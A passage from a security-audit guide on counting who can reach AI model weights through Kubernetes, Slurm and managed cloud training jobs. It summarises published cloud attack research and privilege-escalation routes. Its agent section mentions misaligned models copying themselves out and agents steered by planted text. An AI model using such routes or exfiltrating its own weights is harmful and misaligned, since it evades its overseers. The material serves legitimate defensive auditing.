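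The right to create volumes is more powerful than the right to claim them. Someone who can create a volume can point it at the disk of the machine running the pod, where the pod might find other jobs' data or cached copies of a model. The Kubernetes guidance is to reserve this right for trusted operators and the software that creates volumes automatically.

Weights can also be in a container registry, a service that stores the packaged software from which containers start. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that version 1.36 had made stable a new kind of volume that lets a pod mount files directly from a registry. The announcement lists models among the things developers might package this way. Pods often get their registry passwords from their service account, because Kubernetes copies the account's references to those passwords into any pod that doesn't specify its own. An auditor who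 searches only buckets and file systems would miss weights stored in a registry, and anyone who can choose a pod's service account may be able to mount them.

A job can also reach storage through Secrets. A team that hasn't adopted workload identity may keep a bucket's access key in a Secret, and anyone who can create a pod in the namespace can have the pod read it. Permission to list Secrets also reveals their contents, not just their names. Kubernetes introduced a setting to limit which Secrets a service account's pods could mount, but deprecated it in version 1.32 and now recommends separate namespaces.

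### Access to running jobs, tokens and machines

A person can use a job's identity without creating the job, by running commands inside its existing pod. RBAC treats this as a separate right, which engineers use to find out why a job has stalled. Someone with this right can read whatever the pod's service account can read, along with any weights the job has already loaded. Unlike "create", the right can be limited to pods with particular names. People whose role lets them enter pods but not create them can effectively read every checkpoint those pods can open, even though the role may look like a minor debugging permission.

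Some monitoring tools have a right called nodes/proxy, which gives access to the kubelet, the program that runs pods on each machine. The holder can run commands in every pod on the machine, and these commands bypass Kubernetes' audit log and admission control. Even the "get" form, which looks read-only, is enough to run them. The Kubernetes project strengthened its warning about this in January 2026, and version 1.36 made a set of narrower rights stable so that monitoring tools no longer need the broad one. Upgrading the cluster doesn't remove the broad right from tools that already have it, so an auditor should search for it by name.

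Another right lets its holder request a token for an existing service account without starting a pod. If the cloud provider accepts the token, the holder can read the checkpoint from a laptop, and the storage log will show the service account with no matching job. Older clusters may also have non-expiring tokens stored in Secrets. Kubernetes stopped creating these automatically in version 1.24, but people can still create them by hand.

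Kubernetes stops accepting a pod's token shortly after the pod is deleted, but an outside service that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will accept it until it expires. The cluster's private signing key matters more than any token, because anyone who has it can create a token for any service account. It is the counterpart of Slurm's MUNGE key, though far fewer machines need a copy. Support for keeping the key in an external signing system has been stable since Kubernetes 1.36.

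A privileged pod has few of the usual barriers between a container and its machine, so someone who can run one can take over the machine and read the other pods' data, including their tokens. If a privileged pod can run on the same machine as a job that reads weights, the pod's creator can probably read the weights too, even from a different namespace.

Kubernetes' security documentation defines three standards for pods. "Privileged" has no restrictions. "Baseline" forbids privileged containers and direct access to the machine's disk, among other things, and "Restricted" adds limits such as a ban on running as root. An administrator applies a standard to a namespace with a label, so anyone who can edit the label can switch the namespace to a weaker standard. None of the three restricts which service account a pod may use, so a pod that meets "Restricted" can still read every checkpoint that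 its service account can. A report that a whole cluster complies with "Restricted" therefore doesn't establish who can read the weights.

A few other rights let people obtain any of the above. Someone with the "bind" or "escalate" right can grant themselves permissions they don't have, and someone with "impersonate" can act as another user. People who control the admission software that modifies new pods can change other people's jobs before they start. An auditor should count anyone with these rights as able to read anything the cluster's jobs can read, unless there's a clear reason not to.

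### Services that create pods for other people

When a researcher submits an ordinary Job, Kubernetes checks that the researcher may create Jobs. The job controller then creates the pod under its own service account, so Kubernetes checks the controller's permission to create pods, not the researcher's. Taking away researchers' permission to create pods therefore restricts them very little if they can still create Jobs.

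The researcher's rights determine whether Kubernetes accepts the Job, the controller's rights determine whether a pod starts, and the service account's rights determine what the program can read. Because of this division, if an administrator exempts a controller from the pod security standards, everyone who can submit work to that controller gets the exemption too.

Many AI teams add services of their own that create pods:

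| Service | People to count as submitters | Identity the code runs under |
|---|---|---|
| Training operator | Anyone who may create its type of job | The account in the pod template, which the user can often edit |
| Workflow engine | Anyone who can start or edit a workflow | The account that the workflow names, or "default" |
| Notebook server | Anyone who can log in | The account an administrator chose for notebook pods |
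| Long-running Ray cluster | Anyone who can reach Ray's job interface | The account of Ray's existing pods |
| Tool that deploys files from a code repository | Anyone who can get a change merged | Any account in the namespaces the tool can write to |

A training operator is a controller for jobs that span many machines. RBAC treats the types of job, which include TrainJob, RayJob and JobSet, as separate kinds of object, so an auditor who searches only for the right to create pods and Jobs will miss people who can create a TrainJob. Depending on the operator's design, those people may be able to write the pod template and name any service account in the namespace. If an administrator has fixed the template, they can't choose the account, but their own training code still runs under it.

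Workflow engines run a series of steps, such as preparing data, training a model and evaluating it, usually with a pod for each step. Some people start workflows through a web page, which may use either their own permissions or the engine's. If it uses the engine's, someone with no permissions on the cluster may be able to start a job. Scheduled workflows can keep running under a powerful account after the person who wrote them has left. An auditor should find out who can edit a stored workflow as well as who can start one.

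Notebook servers give each user a web page for writing and running code. The server uses its own permissions to create each user's pod, so the user may not appear in any role binding. Code in a notebook runs under the pod's service account, just as a training job's code does. If that account can read checkpoints, so can everyone who can log in to the notebook server, perhaps the entire research staff.

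A Ray job submitted as a RayJob passes through Kubernetes, which can check and log the request. But many teams keep a Ray cluster running for days and send jobs straight to Ray's own interface. Ray then runs the code in pods that already exist, so Kubernetes has no new request to check and its audit log shows no new job. RBAC doesn't list which people and programs can submit jobs this way, because that depends on which of them can connect to Ray's interface and pass its authentication, if the team has turned that on.

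The auditor can find these services by listing every service account that can create pods or other workloads, since each one belongs to software that can start jobs. The auditor then asks who can give instructions to that software. A training job's own account may appear in the list. Google Cloud warns that if a workload has permission to modify itself, an attacker could make it run under a more powerful account in the same namespace. Kubernetes doesn't let anyone change an existing pod's service account, but a workload that can edit its own template can get a new pod with a different account.

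### Slurm on Kubernetes

Some organisations run Slurm inside Kubernetes so that researchers can keep using the commands they know while the organisation manages one set of machines. SchedMD's Slinky project supports this in two ways, which affect access to weights differently.

In the first, Slurm itself runs in pods. Each compute node is a long-running pod in which Slurm starts researchers' jobs. A job uses the submitter's UID for shared files and the pod's service account for everything that relies on Kubernetes tokens. All researchers' jobs on that node share the service account. By default, the token file that Kubernetes adds to a pod can be readable by every account inside it, so running a job under the submitter's UID doesn't necessarily stop the job from reading the token. If the pod's service account can read the checkpoint bucket, so can everyone who may submit a Slurm job there,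 whatever the file permissions are.

People with Kubernetes permissions can also bypass Slurm's rules. Slurm's pods usually get the shared key that proves users' identities from a Secret. Anyone who can create a pod in Slurm's namespace can mount that Secret and use the key to submit jobs as any user. Anyone who can open a root session in a compute node's pod can act under any UID there. An auditor who runs only the Slurm checks would find correct file permissions and miss both groups. Slurm's namespace should contain only Slurm, and the list of people who can read the weights should include everyone who can create or enter pods in that namespace.

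In the second arrangement, Slurm only decides where Kubernetes pods run, and the pods' service accounts determine what they can read. A Slurm account or partition may limit the machines a researcher can use, but it doesn't change the identity in the pod's request. The audit is therefore the same as for any other Kubernetes job.

In either arrangement, the auditor can submit one test job through Slurm and another directly through Kubernetes, and record the UID and service account each runs under. If researchers can use both routes, the less restrictive one determines how well the weights are protected.

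### Changes in Kubernetes in 2026

Kubernetes released versions 1.36 in April and 1.37 in August. Neither announcement includes a change to the rule that anyone who can create a pod can choose any service account in its namespace. Some other changes in these releases affect an audit.

Kubernetes 1.36 permanently disabled the old gitRepo volume type, which could let an attacker run code as root on a machine. It also made user namespaces stable, which map root inside a container to an unprivileged user on the machine, so a program that escapes its container can do less damage. Pods have to request this protection, and it doesn't limit which volumes or service accounts they can use.

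The same release moved a stricter form of impersonation to beta, the stage before stable. Under the new checks, a support tool needs one permission to impersonate an identity and another for each kind of action it takes on that identity's behalf. But existing impersonation permissions keep working, so an auditor can't assume upgrading a cluster removed the broad ones.

Kubernetes version 1.37 made pod certificates stable (Kubernetes, 2026). A pod can request a certificate from a named issuer as another way to prove its identity. If a storage service accepts these certificates, an audit that follows only service account tokens will miss this access. Version 1.37 also moved to beta a feature that loads admission rules from files on the management servers. These rules apply as soon as the server starts, and people can't remove them through Kubernetes' normal interface, which would help any company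 that relied on such rules to control which service accounts jobs use.

An experimental feature in Kubernetes 1.37 can save the state of a running pod and restore it later. The project calls this snapshot of the running program a checkpoint, which is different from a checkpoint of model weights. Jimenez Cerrada (2026), in *Kubernetes 1.37*, explains that the feature is meant for saving a pod once it has finished loading, so that it can start faster next time. In the example given there, the snapshot is a file on the machine's disk. A snapshot of a pod that had just loaded a model could therefore contain the weights, outside the storage where the company normally keeps them. The feature is off by default. Where an administrator has turned it on, the auditor should find out who can create, restore and read the snapshots.

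As of version 1.37, Kubernetes also records by default how long each storage claim has gone without a pod using it. An auditor can use this record to find old volumes that may still hold forgotten checkpoints and that anyone allowed to create pods in the namespace can still mount.

Kubernetes 1.38 is due on 16 December 2026, according to the release calendar. Managed services and large training clusters often run older versions, so an auditor should record each cluster's version and check which of these features are enabled before relying on them.

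## Checking the identities that managed training services supply

On Kubernetes, a submitter chooses the job's identity from service accounts that the company has created. On a managed training service, a customer sends the cloud provider a program and the location of some data, and the provider runs the program on machines that the customer doesn't administer. If the customer doesn't specify an identity, the job may run under one that the provider created, whose default permissions can be much broader than the submitter's.

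### Google's service agents

Vertex AI, which Google now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is Google's service for training and running models. Customers divide their work into projects, each with its own storage buckets and permissions. A custom job, which trains a model with the customer's own code, runs in a separate project that Google manages. The job still has to read data in the customer's project, so Google gives it a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages.

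Custom jobs use the Custom Code Service Agent by default. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, a job's access depends on this identity, not on the person who created the job. The agent's standard role lets it read, write and delete files in the project's buckets. Google Cloud warns that the right to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" and "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project, including storage. Google's ready-made administrator and editor roles for the platform both include this right.

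An auditor can easily miss this identity. Google creates it when someone first runs custom training code in a project, so a list of bucket readers made before then would leave it out. An auditor may also not see the roles that Google grants to its own agents without ticking a checkbox on the console's permissions page. The agent's role also includes the right to create custom jobs, so one job can start another.

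### From one permission to every bucket

*ModeLeak* (November 2024), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed what these permissions allow in practice. The researchers worked in their own project, starting with the right to create custom jobs. They submitted a job containing their own code, which ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. This let them create storage buckets and read, write to or delete any bucket in the project. Any checkpoint in those buckets would have been exposed. They could also read every table in BigQuery, Google's database for analysing large datasets. The security news site SC Media noted that the agent had far more permissions than it needed to start the job.

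The researchers also downloaded software from Google's internal repositories, although they couldn't determine how much of it was open to them.

In 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a similar result on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. In these agents, a language model can call tools, which are ordinary code written by a developer, so deploying an agent is another way to submit a job. Unit 42 built and deployed an agent and found that it ran under a different service agent, which could read every bucket in the project but, unlike the Custom Code Service Agent, had no permission to change the files.

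The agent's identity could also read restricted software images belonging to Google and some deployment files in the Google-managed project, but Google's controls blocked it from opening one restricted Google bucket. The scope of its credentials included Gmail and Google Drive, but by default the identity lacked the separate permissions needed to read a company's data there.

If a company keeps checkpoints in the same project as a customer service agent that runs on Agent Engine, a developer who can deploy a new version of that agent may be able to read the checkpoints. So may whoever wrote any third-party agent that the company deploys. The company might overlook this risk because it doesn't think of Agent Engine as part of its training system.

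In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of the security company XM Cyber reached the same two Google identities with weaker starting permissions. In one test, permission to update an existing agent was enough to gain the access of Agent Engine's default identity. In the other, they started with the read-only Viewer role for Vertex AI. If the project had a managed Ray cluster, a user with that role could open an administrator's session on the cluster's main machine, which ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. The user could then read and write the customer's storage buckets.

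The Custom Code Service Agent's role includes permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts, but in the Ray test, the credentials on the machine were too narrow in scope to use it. A role's list of permissions can therefore overstate what a job can do. An auditor can test the job's actual access with a harmless file, as on Slurm and Kubernetes.

Shparaga and Hasson describe both routes as confused deputy attacks.

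### Reaching other models and other customers

Google's service agents have default access only to the customer's own project. Researchers have also crossed boundaries that the providers meant to enforce.

*ModeLeak* described a second problem, which began with deploying a model rather than training one. A model's files can include code, which the service runs when it deploys the model. Unit 42 altered a model, deployed it in a test project, and found that its code ran under an account with read-only access to the separate project where Google kept deployed models. Workload identity also let that account view the Kubernetes clusters running them. The researchers were able to copy every model deployed from their project, including those deployed by other teams.

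For language models, the copied files included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to an existing model. Google's console didn't let users export these fine-tuned models, so a company could reasonably have believed that its staff couldn't take the weights. An adapter is of little use without the model it modifies, and Unit 42 didn't report obtaining Google's underlying language models.

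An attacker could take this route by publishing a tampered model in a public repository and waiting until someone with permission to deploy models used it. The attacker would need neither a dishonest employee nor an account with the victim.

*SAPwned* (July 2024), from the cloud security company Wiz, reported a failure that was more serious because it crossed the boundary between customers. SAP AI Core, a service from the business software company SAP, runs many customers' jobs in a shared environment. Wiz's researchers started as an ordinary customer with basic permission to create AI projects. They submitted training jobs, and SAP's Kubernetes cluster ran their code in a pod, as designed.

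At first the pod could do little. SAP's admission control stopped it from running as root, and a network proxy prevented it from reaching SAP's internal systems. But admission control let the job choose almost any other UID, including the proxy's own, and the network restrictions didn't apply to the proxy. Once the researchers were past the restrictions, they found internal services that asked for no credentials:

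- Six shared file systems held code and training datasets, sorted by customer.
- A server for installing software allowed the researchers to become administrators of the whole cluster.
- As administrators, they could have entered other customers' pods and taken their models and data.
- They could also read cloud credentials that customers had stored with SAP. Wiz tested this by retrieving the credentials for its own accounts with Amazon and other companies.

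The stored credentials also put data outside SAP at risk. A customer might keep its checkpoints in an Amazon bucket and give SAP AI Core a key so that training jobs could read them. Another customer could then have reached that key through its own training job, even if the two companies shared only the training service.

Unlike the identities of the Google jobs, the SAP job's original identity gave the researchers little access, so they also needed a gap in admission control and several internal services that trusted anything on the network. Wiz concluded that SAP could have reduced the attack to a minor incident by securing those services, because the attack relied on a single barrier failing.

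### Flaws and default permissions

An auditor needs to know whether a published study describes a flaw in the service or a problem caused by a default permission. The provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but exposure from a default permission usually continues until each customer changes its own settings.

| Finding | Cause | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|
| A custom job could read every bucket in its Google project | Default permissions | Google fixed the issue that Unit 42 reported, but still lists these permissions |
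| A deployed model could copy the project's other models | Flaw in Google's service | Google fixed it |
| A training job could reach other SAP customers' data | Several flaws in SAP's service | SAP fixed them all by 15 May 2024 |
| A deployed agent could read every bucket in its Google project | Default permissions | Google revised its documentation and advised customers to supply their own service account |
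| A user with a viewer's role could control a managed Ray cluster | Default configuration | Google replied that it was "working as intended" |

Unit 42 called the first finding a vulnerability and reported that Google had fixed it. But Google's current documentation still gives the Custom Code Service Agent permission to read the project's buckets, and describes the right to create custom jobs as equivalent to broad access. People who can create custom jobs may therefore still be able to reach a company's stored checkpoints.

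Google's published list already included the Agent Engine permissions when Unit 42 did its study. Unit 42 said that the security consequences of documented behaviour may still not be obvious, and Google responded by explaining more fully how the service uses accounts. Google has also changed how agents are deployed, so Unit 42's original test may no longer work as written, but this doesn't show that the default identity now has fewer permissions.

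Broad default permissions are practical because a training service has to read the customer's data, and customers would struggle to run a first job if they had to configure an identity beforehand. They become a problem when a company adds checkpoints to a project that previously held only training data, because the service agent gains access to the checkpoints without anyone having to approve it.

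Google replied that the behaviour was "working as intended" before Shparaga and Hasson published in January 2026, and passed their report to its product team. The behaviour may have changed since then, so an auditor should check it on a current cluster.

Wiz reported the flaws to SAP on 25 January 2024, and SAP released a first fix on 16 February. Twelve days later, Wiz reported that it had bypassed that fix using two new vulnerabilities. SAP finished fixing the flaws in May. Wiz said the research compromised no customer data.

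### Supplying the job's identity

Google's main advice to Agent Engine customers was to replace the default identity with their own service account. Google offers the same option for custom training jobs, and gives the example of a project where many people can launch jobs but each person's jobs can read only a particular bucket.

According to Google Cloud, a submitter who names a custom service account for a job needs the actAs permission on that account. If a company grants actAs on an account that can read model weights to six people, only those six can choose it for their jobs. Kubernetes has no equivalent check when a submitter names an account.

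However, if the request leaves out the account, the job runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, and the submitter needs no actAs right to use it. A company could create a restricted account for every team and still leave each team able to use the broad default. Google has a setting that forces all workloads on a reserved set of machines to use a custom account, but an auditor needs to check that jobs run elsewhere can't use the default. Keeping checkpoints in a different project also helps, because the service agent's standard role doesn't cover that project unless someone grants the agent access there.

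Custom accounts have other limits that affect an audit:

- For batch inference, which runs a model on a large set of inputs, Google's service agent still reads the storage even if the customer has supplied an account.
- Google also uses its default account to fetch the software image for a job, so custom accounts don't control access to models packaged in images.
- A project can have at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service. A company with 60 researchers in one project couldn't give each of them a separate account.

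### Who chooses the role on SageMaker and Azure

Amazon and Microsoft handle the choice of identity differently. The table compares the usual arrangement for training jobs on all three services.

| Service | Job's usual identity | Who chooses it | Right needed to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Vertex AI | Google's Custom Code Service Agent | The submitter, who may name a custom account | actAs on a custom account; no such right for the default |
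| Amazon SageMaker | An execution role in the customer's account | The submitter, in the request | PassRole for that role |
| Azure Machine Learning | The compute cluster's managed identity | The person who configures the cluster | Managed Identity Operator, or another role with the same rights |

AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that a request for a training job specifies an execution role, which SageMaker uses to read the customer's data. The caller must have PassRole, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service. An administrator can limit PassRole to roles that can't read weights, which prevents a researcher who can create training jobs from running one under a role that can.

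Administrators can also grant PassRole for every role, which removes most of this protection. Several of AWS's sample policies do this, but let the holder pass roles only to SageMaker. That restriction doesn't protect the weights, because every SageMaker execution role can be passed to SageMaker. One of the samples is for notebooks, so anyone who can run code in a notebook with that policy could start a training job under a more powerful role. Detection.FYI's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal*, a rule for spotting suspicious activity, describes combining broad PassRole with permission to create SageMaker jobs as a way to escalate privileges.

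Such broad grants may be common, since they quickly clear an error. A user without PassRole sees a message refusing the request, and AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon SageMaker AI Identity and Access* explains that someone must update the user's policies. An administrator in a hurry may allow every role instead of finding out which one the user needs.

The execution role's permissions matter just as much. AWS's ready-made policy, AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, is narrower than Google's default. It lets the role read and write stored files only if the bucket or file name contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue", with some variations in capitalization. But AWS's training example saves its output under a path containing "sagemaker". If a team saves its checkpoints the same way, every role in the account with this policy may be able to read them.

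A company that writes its own policy can grant even broader access. AWS's first sample policy for training jobs lets the role read files in any bucket. AWS then shows how to restrict the policy to named files, but someone who copied only the first sample would create a job identity that could read all the company's checkpoints.

People can also submit SageMaker jobs through AWS Batch, which manages job queues. AWS gives Batch its own role for passing customers' execution roles to SageMaker. An auditor should therefore find out who can add jobs to these queues and whether AWS checks that they are allowed to use the execution roles they specify.

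Azure Machine Learning attaches the identity to the machines instead of the request. According to Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services*, an administrator assigns a managed identity to a compute cluster, and code in the cluster's jobs can use it to reach other services. Microsoft states that the cluster's identity, rather than the submitting user's, needs permission to read the storage. Anyone permitted to use the cluster can therefore use its identity, much as users of a Slurm partition may get the role attached to its nodes.

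A cluster can have several managed identities, and a job's code can choose which one to use. If an administrator adds an identity for one team's evaluation jobs, every other team that uses the cluster can run code under that identity too.

The current version of Microsoft's software kit also allows a job to read data as its submitter. Such a job can read largely the same data that its submitter can read directly, as is normally the case on Slurm. But the submitter controls this setting and could choose the cluster's identity instead if it can read more. The setting therefore protects a checkpoint only if the company grants read access to approved users' own accounts and not to the cluster's identity.

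Azure also has a route to the weights that doesn't require a job. A workspace, a shared environment for a team's machine learning work, can store the keys that its jobs use to read data. Microsoft warns that other users of the workspace may be able to retrieve those keys. The built-in Data Scientist role includes the necessary permission, so a researcher with that role may be able to read a checkpoint from outside the cluster.

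Several workspaces may share a storage account. Microsoft offers an isolation setting that limits each workspace's identity to that workspace's data, but it's off by default for standalone workspaces, and administrators can turn it on only when they create a workspace.

### Evidence about frontier laboratories

The studies show that permission to run code on commercial services was enough to reach stored data that the submitter had no permission to read. The evidence for Google is especially strong, because researchers at two companies reached the same identities and Google's documentation confirms the permissions those identities had. The evidence for SAP is Wiz's account and SAP's acknowledgement and fixes. Palo Alto Networks, Wiz and XM Cyber sell security products and benefit from alarming findings, but the providers' responses support the main facts.

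None of the studies examined a frontier laboratory's own cluster. A laboratory that trains its models on its own Slurm or Kubernetes machines wouldn't have Google's service agents there, and one that uses Vertex AI may already have replaced the default identities. The researchers also didn't try to remove terabytes of weights from a defended network, so their work doesn't show how long such a theft would take or whether anyone would notice.

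It's also hard to say how common these weaknesses are. SC Media noted that SAP was the third AI service on which Wiz reported a failure to separate customers, after Hugging Face and Replicate. Wiz examined several services but didn't say how many withstood similar tests.

A laboratory could still have the same problem in two ways. It might train its main models on a private cluster but copy checkpoints into a cloud project for smaller tasks, such as evaluation or fine-tuning. Or its platform team might build an internal training service that runs everyone's jobs under a single powerful account. In that case the platform team is acting as the provider, and an auditor should ask it the same questions they would ask an outside company.

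### Questions for a managed service

The auditor should get written answers for each kind of work the service accepts, including training, batch inference, notebooks, deployed models and agents. The auditor should also confirm the important answers with a test job.

1. Which identity does the job use if the request doesn't specify one?
2. Which buckets, databases and software images can that identity read, and will it automatically gain access to new ones?
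3. Can the customer make the service reject jobs that use the provider's default identity?
4. What right does a person need to choose a different identity, and which people and programs have that right for all identities?
5. Who can change a job, enter it while it's running, or open a session on its machine? Do any read-only roles allow this?
6. Which operations still use the provider's identity after the customer supplies its own?
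7. Where does the provider keep copies of the customer's models, and which identities can read those copies?
8. What prevents one customer's job from reaching another customer's data or stored credentials, and when did someone outside the company last test it?
9. How will the provider tell customers if it changes a default identity's permissions?

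## Listing everyone who can reach a checkpoint through a job

Checking Slurm, Kubernetes and the managed services gives an auditor several partial lists, such as the accounts that can open a bucket and the people who can create jobs in a namespace. No single list shows how many people can read a particular checkpoint. To find that number, the auditor combines them into one list of names, in five steps:

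1. Find every copy of the checkpoint.
2. List the people and the job identities that may read each copy.
3. List the people who can run code as each of those identities.
4. Look for other identities that can start jobs as the ones already listed, and repeat step 3 for them until no new names appear.
5. Remove duplicates.

### The formula for effective readers

The effective readers of a checkpoint are all the people who can read it, directly or through a job. For a checkpoint w:

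**effective readers of w = D(w) ∪ ⋃ C(i), for all i in R(w)**

D(w) is the set of people with direct read access to at least one copy of w. R(w) is the set of job identities that can read at least one copy, and C(i) is the set of people who can run code as identity i. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, keeping each name once, and the larger ⋃ does the same for all the C(i) sets.

C(i) includes people who reach i through another identity. If identity j can start jobs as i, everyone in C(j) is also in C(i). Sometimes two identities can each start jobs as the other, so the auditor can't finish either list before starting the other. The auditor can instead add names to both lists in rounds, which must end because the company has a limited number of people.

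The auditor also needs a rule for people who can reach the weights only with help. A workable rule is to count anyone who can do so without a second person's approval and to keep a separate list of those who need it. An engineer who can change a training program alone is counted, while one who needs a colleague to approve the change goes on the separate list. That list still matters because a reviewer can miss a few harmful lines in a long change.

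### An example with 212 readers

Suppose a company keeps a checkpoint in one bucket. The bucket's rules list six people and two service accounts, one for training jobs and one for evaluation jobs. On the cluster, 180 people can run jobs under the training account and 60 under the evaluation account, and 40 of those 60 can use both.

The company's build system, which tests and packages code whenever someone changes it, can also start training jobs. 25 people can change the build system's code without anyone's approval. The auditor has already counted 15 of them, along with four of the six people named in the bucket's rules.

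| Route to the checkpoint | People | Already counted | New | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training account | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Evaluation account | 60 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Build system's code | 25 | 15 | 10 | 210 |
| Named in the bucket's rules | 6 | 4 | 2 | 212 |

The total is 180 + 20 + 10 + 2 = 212 people. Adding up the groups without removing duplicates would have given 271. A review of the bucket's rules alone would have found six people. The other 206 have access only because of decisions about the cluster and the build system. RAND's SL3 would let at most 100 people run arbitrary code against the weights, and here 210 can.

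The "new" column depends on the order in which the auditor counts the groups. If the company stopped the evaluation account from reading the bucket, the total would fall by at most 20, and by less if some of those 20 people could also change the build system's code. The auditor should therefore record every route each person has, not just the first one found, so that the company can calculate the effect of a change before making it.

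### Finding the copies and their readers

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a copy of w. A checkpoint from the last day of a training run may perform almost as well as the final one, and a fine-tuned version keeps most of the original model's abilities. It's simplest to treat all files whose theft would do similar harm as copies of the same checkpoint.

The training program's settings show where it wrote its checkpoints. The auditor can then check the jobs that read them, since an evaluation or conversion job may have saved another copy elsewhere. Searching all storage for very large files should find some of the remaining copies, including backups and files on notebook servers.

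Comparing hashes (short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents) finds only exact copies. It misses a copy that someone has split into smaller files or saved at lower numerical precision, even though such a copy can still run. The auditor should therefore ask the teams that convert and deploy models where they keep their output.

For each copy, the auditor lists the people and identities that the storage rules allow to read it. Anyone who can change those rules without someone else's approval also belongs on the list, because they can add themselves. Reading an encrypted copy requires permission to use the key as well as to read the file.

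If a 300-person engineering group can read a backup of the bucket in the example, the checkpoint has at least 300 effective readers, even if the company tightly restricts access to the original.

### People who can change what a job runs

Listing the people who may submit jobs is only part of finding C(i). Someone who can't submit a job may be able to change the code that other people's jobs run, and that code has the job's identity. These indirect submitters include people who can alter:

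- a container image that the job starts from, or an older image used to build it
- a start-up script or a directory of shared code
- a package that the job installs
- a model file that can run code when a program loads it.

Model files are easy to overlook because people tend to think of them as data. Many Python programs save models in pickle format, which can include instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026), a researcher at Unit 42, demonstrated an attack that used such a file on Google's Vertex AI. Using an account with no access to the victim's project, Hadad replaced a model while the victim was uploading it. When the service loaded the replacement, code in the file obtained the credentials of the service account running the model.

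Google fixed the flaw in its upload software in April 2026, but loading a pickle file can still run code. The auditor should therefore list anyone who can replace a pickle file that a job with access to weights will load. If the job loads only formats that store numbers and no code, people who can change those files don't need to be on the list.

SpecterOps' *Protecting GitHub Environments with BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) recounts a breach documented by the incident-response company Mandiant. A malicious package on a developer's computer gave attackers a token for GitHub, where the victim kept its code. Amazon's cloud trusted the victim's GitHub workflows, and the attackers used that trust to obtain an administrator role. Within 72 hours they had taken data from production storage buckets. A build system trusted in the same way could expose a checkpoint bucket, though the data taken in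 this breach wasn't model weights.

To find indirect submitters, the auditor can take a recent job for each identity in R(w), list everything it loaded before and during its run, and identify who can change each item. This works well for things the company controls, but a popular open-source library may have hundreds of outside contributors, so a separate list of the outside packages each job depends on is more useful than the contributors' names. If the company installs packages only from its own approved copies, the auditor lists the people who can update those copies.

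Anyone who can read a stored credential for i also belongs in C(i), because the credential lets them act as i without submitting a job. *Taming the Attack Graph* (Crandell, 2025) describes an example from a test of a client's defences. The client used GitHub's secret-scanning service, which looks for passwords and keys that developers have saved in code by mistake. The service had found many, and its alerts displayed them in full. Crandell's team read the alerts using an administrator's token they had obtained, and found a working Google Cloud service account credential with the access they needed.

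Crandell calls a place that holds credentials for many systems a "credential watering hole". Examples are build systems, container registries, wikis and shared folders of configuration files. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. If a wiki page contains a key to the training account, everyone who can read the page is an effective reader of the checkpoint.

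Stricter rules about code also change who belongs in C(i). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, would ban interactive coding on systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights and allow only tested and signed code to run there. An auditor of such a system would focus less on who can submit jobs and more on who writes, tests and signs the code.

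### AI agents with permission to submit jobs

An AI agent that can submit jobs might read a checkpoint itself or give other people a way to read it. The formula counts people, so the auditor should report agents separately, for example as "212 people and three agents". Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned models that might try to copy themselves out as a distinct form of insider threat, so an agent may need its own entry even if only one trusted engineer can give it instructions.

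The auditor then adds the people who can use the agent to run code, because agents often have more access than the people using them. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, notes that agents rarely act as the user who invoked them, and that an employee with few permissions may be able to use an agent that has its maker's credentials. If 90 people can ask a research agent to write and run an experiment under the training account, all 90 belong in C(i). The auditor doesn't add them if they can only choose from a fixed list of evaluations, because they then can't choose the code.

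Some people can influence an agent they don't have permission to use, because the agent reads text they've written. *GitInject* (2026), a study of AI agents in build systems, found that whether such text can lead to a stolen credential depends on whether the workflow leaves a token in the agent's workspace and which commands the agent may run. The auditor should check both settings before leaving these people off the list.

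### What access-review tools can answer

Cloud providers offer tools that do much of step 2. In June 2025, AWS added a daily check to its IAM Access Analyzer that lists every user and role in a customer's organisation with access to chosen storage buckets (AWS, 2025). The check combines the bucket's own policy with each identity's policies and any organisation-wide limits, which would be slow and error-prone to do by hand.

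The results list the role but not the people who can run jobs under it. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* also notes that this check isn't available to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer can list the identities that can read a bucket. If some of these are service accounts, it can also check for six permissions to find people who can act as those accounts. This option doesn't appear in the web console, and Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* shows that it's off by default. An auditor who runs an ordinary query could easily stop at the service accounts and miss the people who can act as them.

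Even with the option on, the search leaves out permission to change a service account's own access policy, according to DZone, a website for software developers. Google's published list of the six permissions the search covers confirms the omission. Someone with the omitted permission can grant themselves one of those six, so the auditor needs a second query for each service account.

Policy Analyzer also does not account for Kubernetes' role-based access control. For a checkpoint that Kubernetes jobs read, it might return the right service account but none of the people who can create a pod that uses that account.

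| Question | Where to find the answer | Information still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which identities can read this bucket? | AWS's or Google's analyser | People who can run jobs as those identities |
| Who can act as this Google service account? | Google's analyser, with the extra option and a second query | People who can reach it through Kubernetes |
| Who can create jobs in this namespace? | Kubernetes role bindings | Group members, and the account's cloud permissions |
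| Who belongs to this group? | The company's directory | What the group can do on each system |
| Who can change this image or package? | The registry or code repository | The identity of the jobs that load it |
| Who can read this checkpoint through a job? | All of the above, joined together | Routes that the auditor hasn't found |

### Joining the systems in an access graph

The auditor can combine these answers in an access graph, a diagram in which each person, group, account and bucket is a point. An arrow from one point to another means the first can use or control the second. A person is an effective reader if a chain of arrows leads from them to a copy of the checkpoint. As in a Kubernetes audit, working backwards from the checkpoint is easier.

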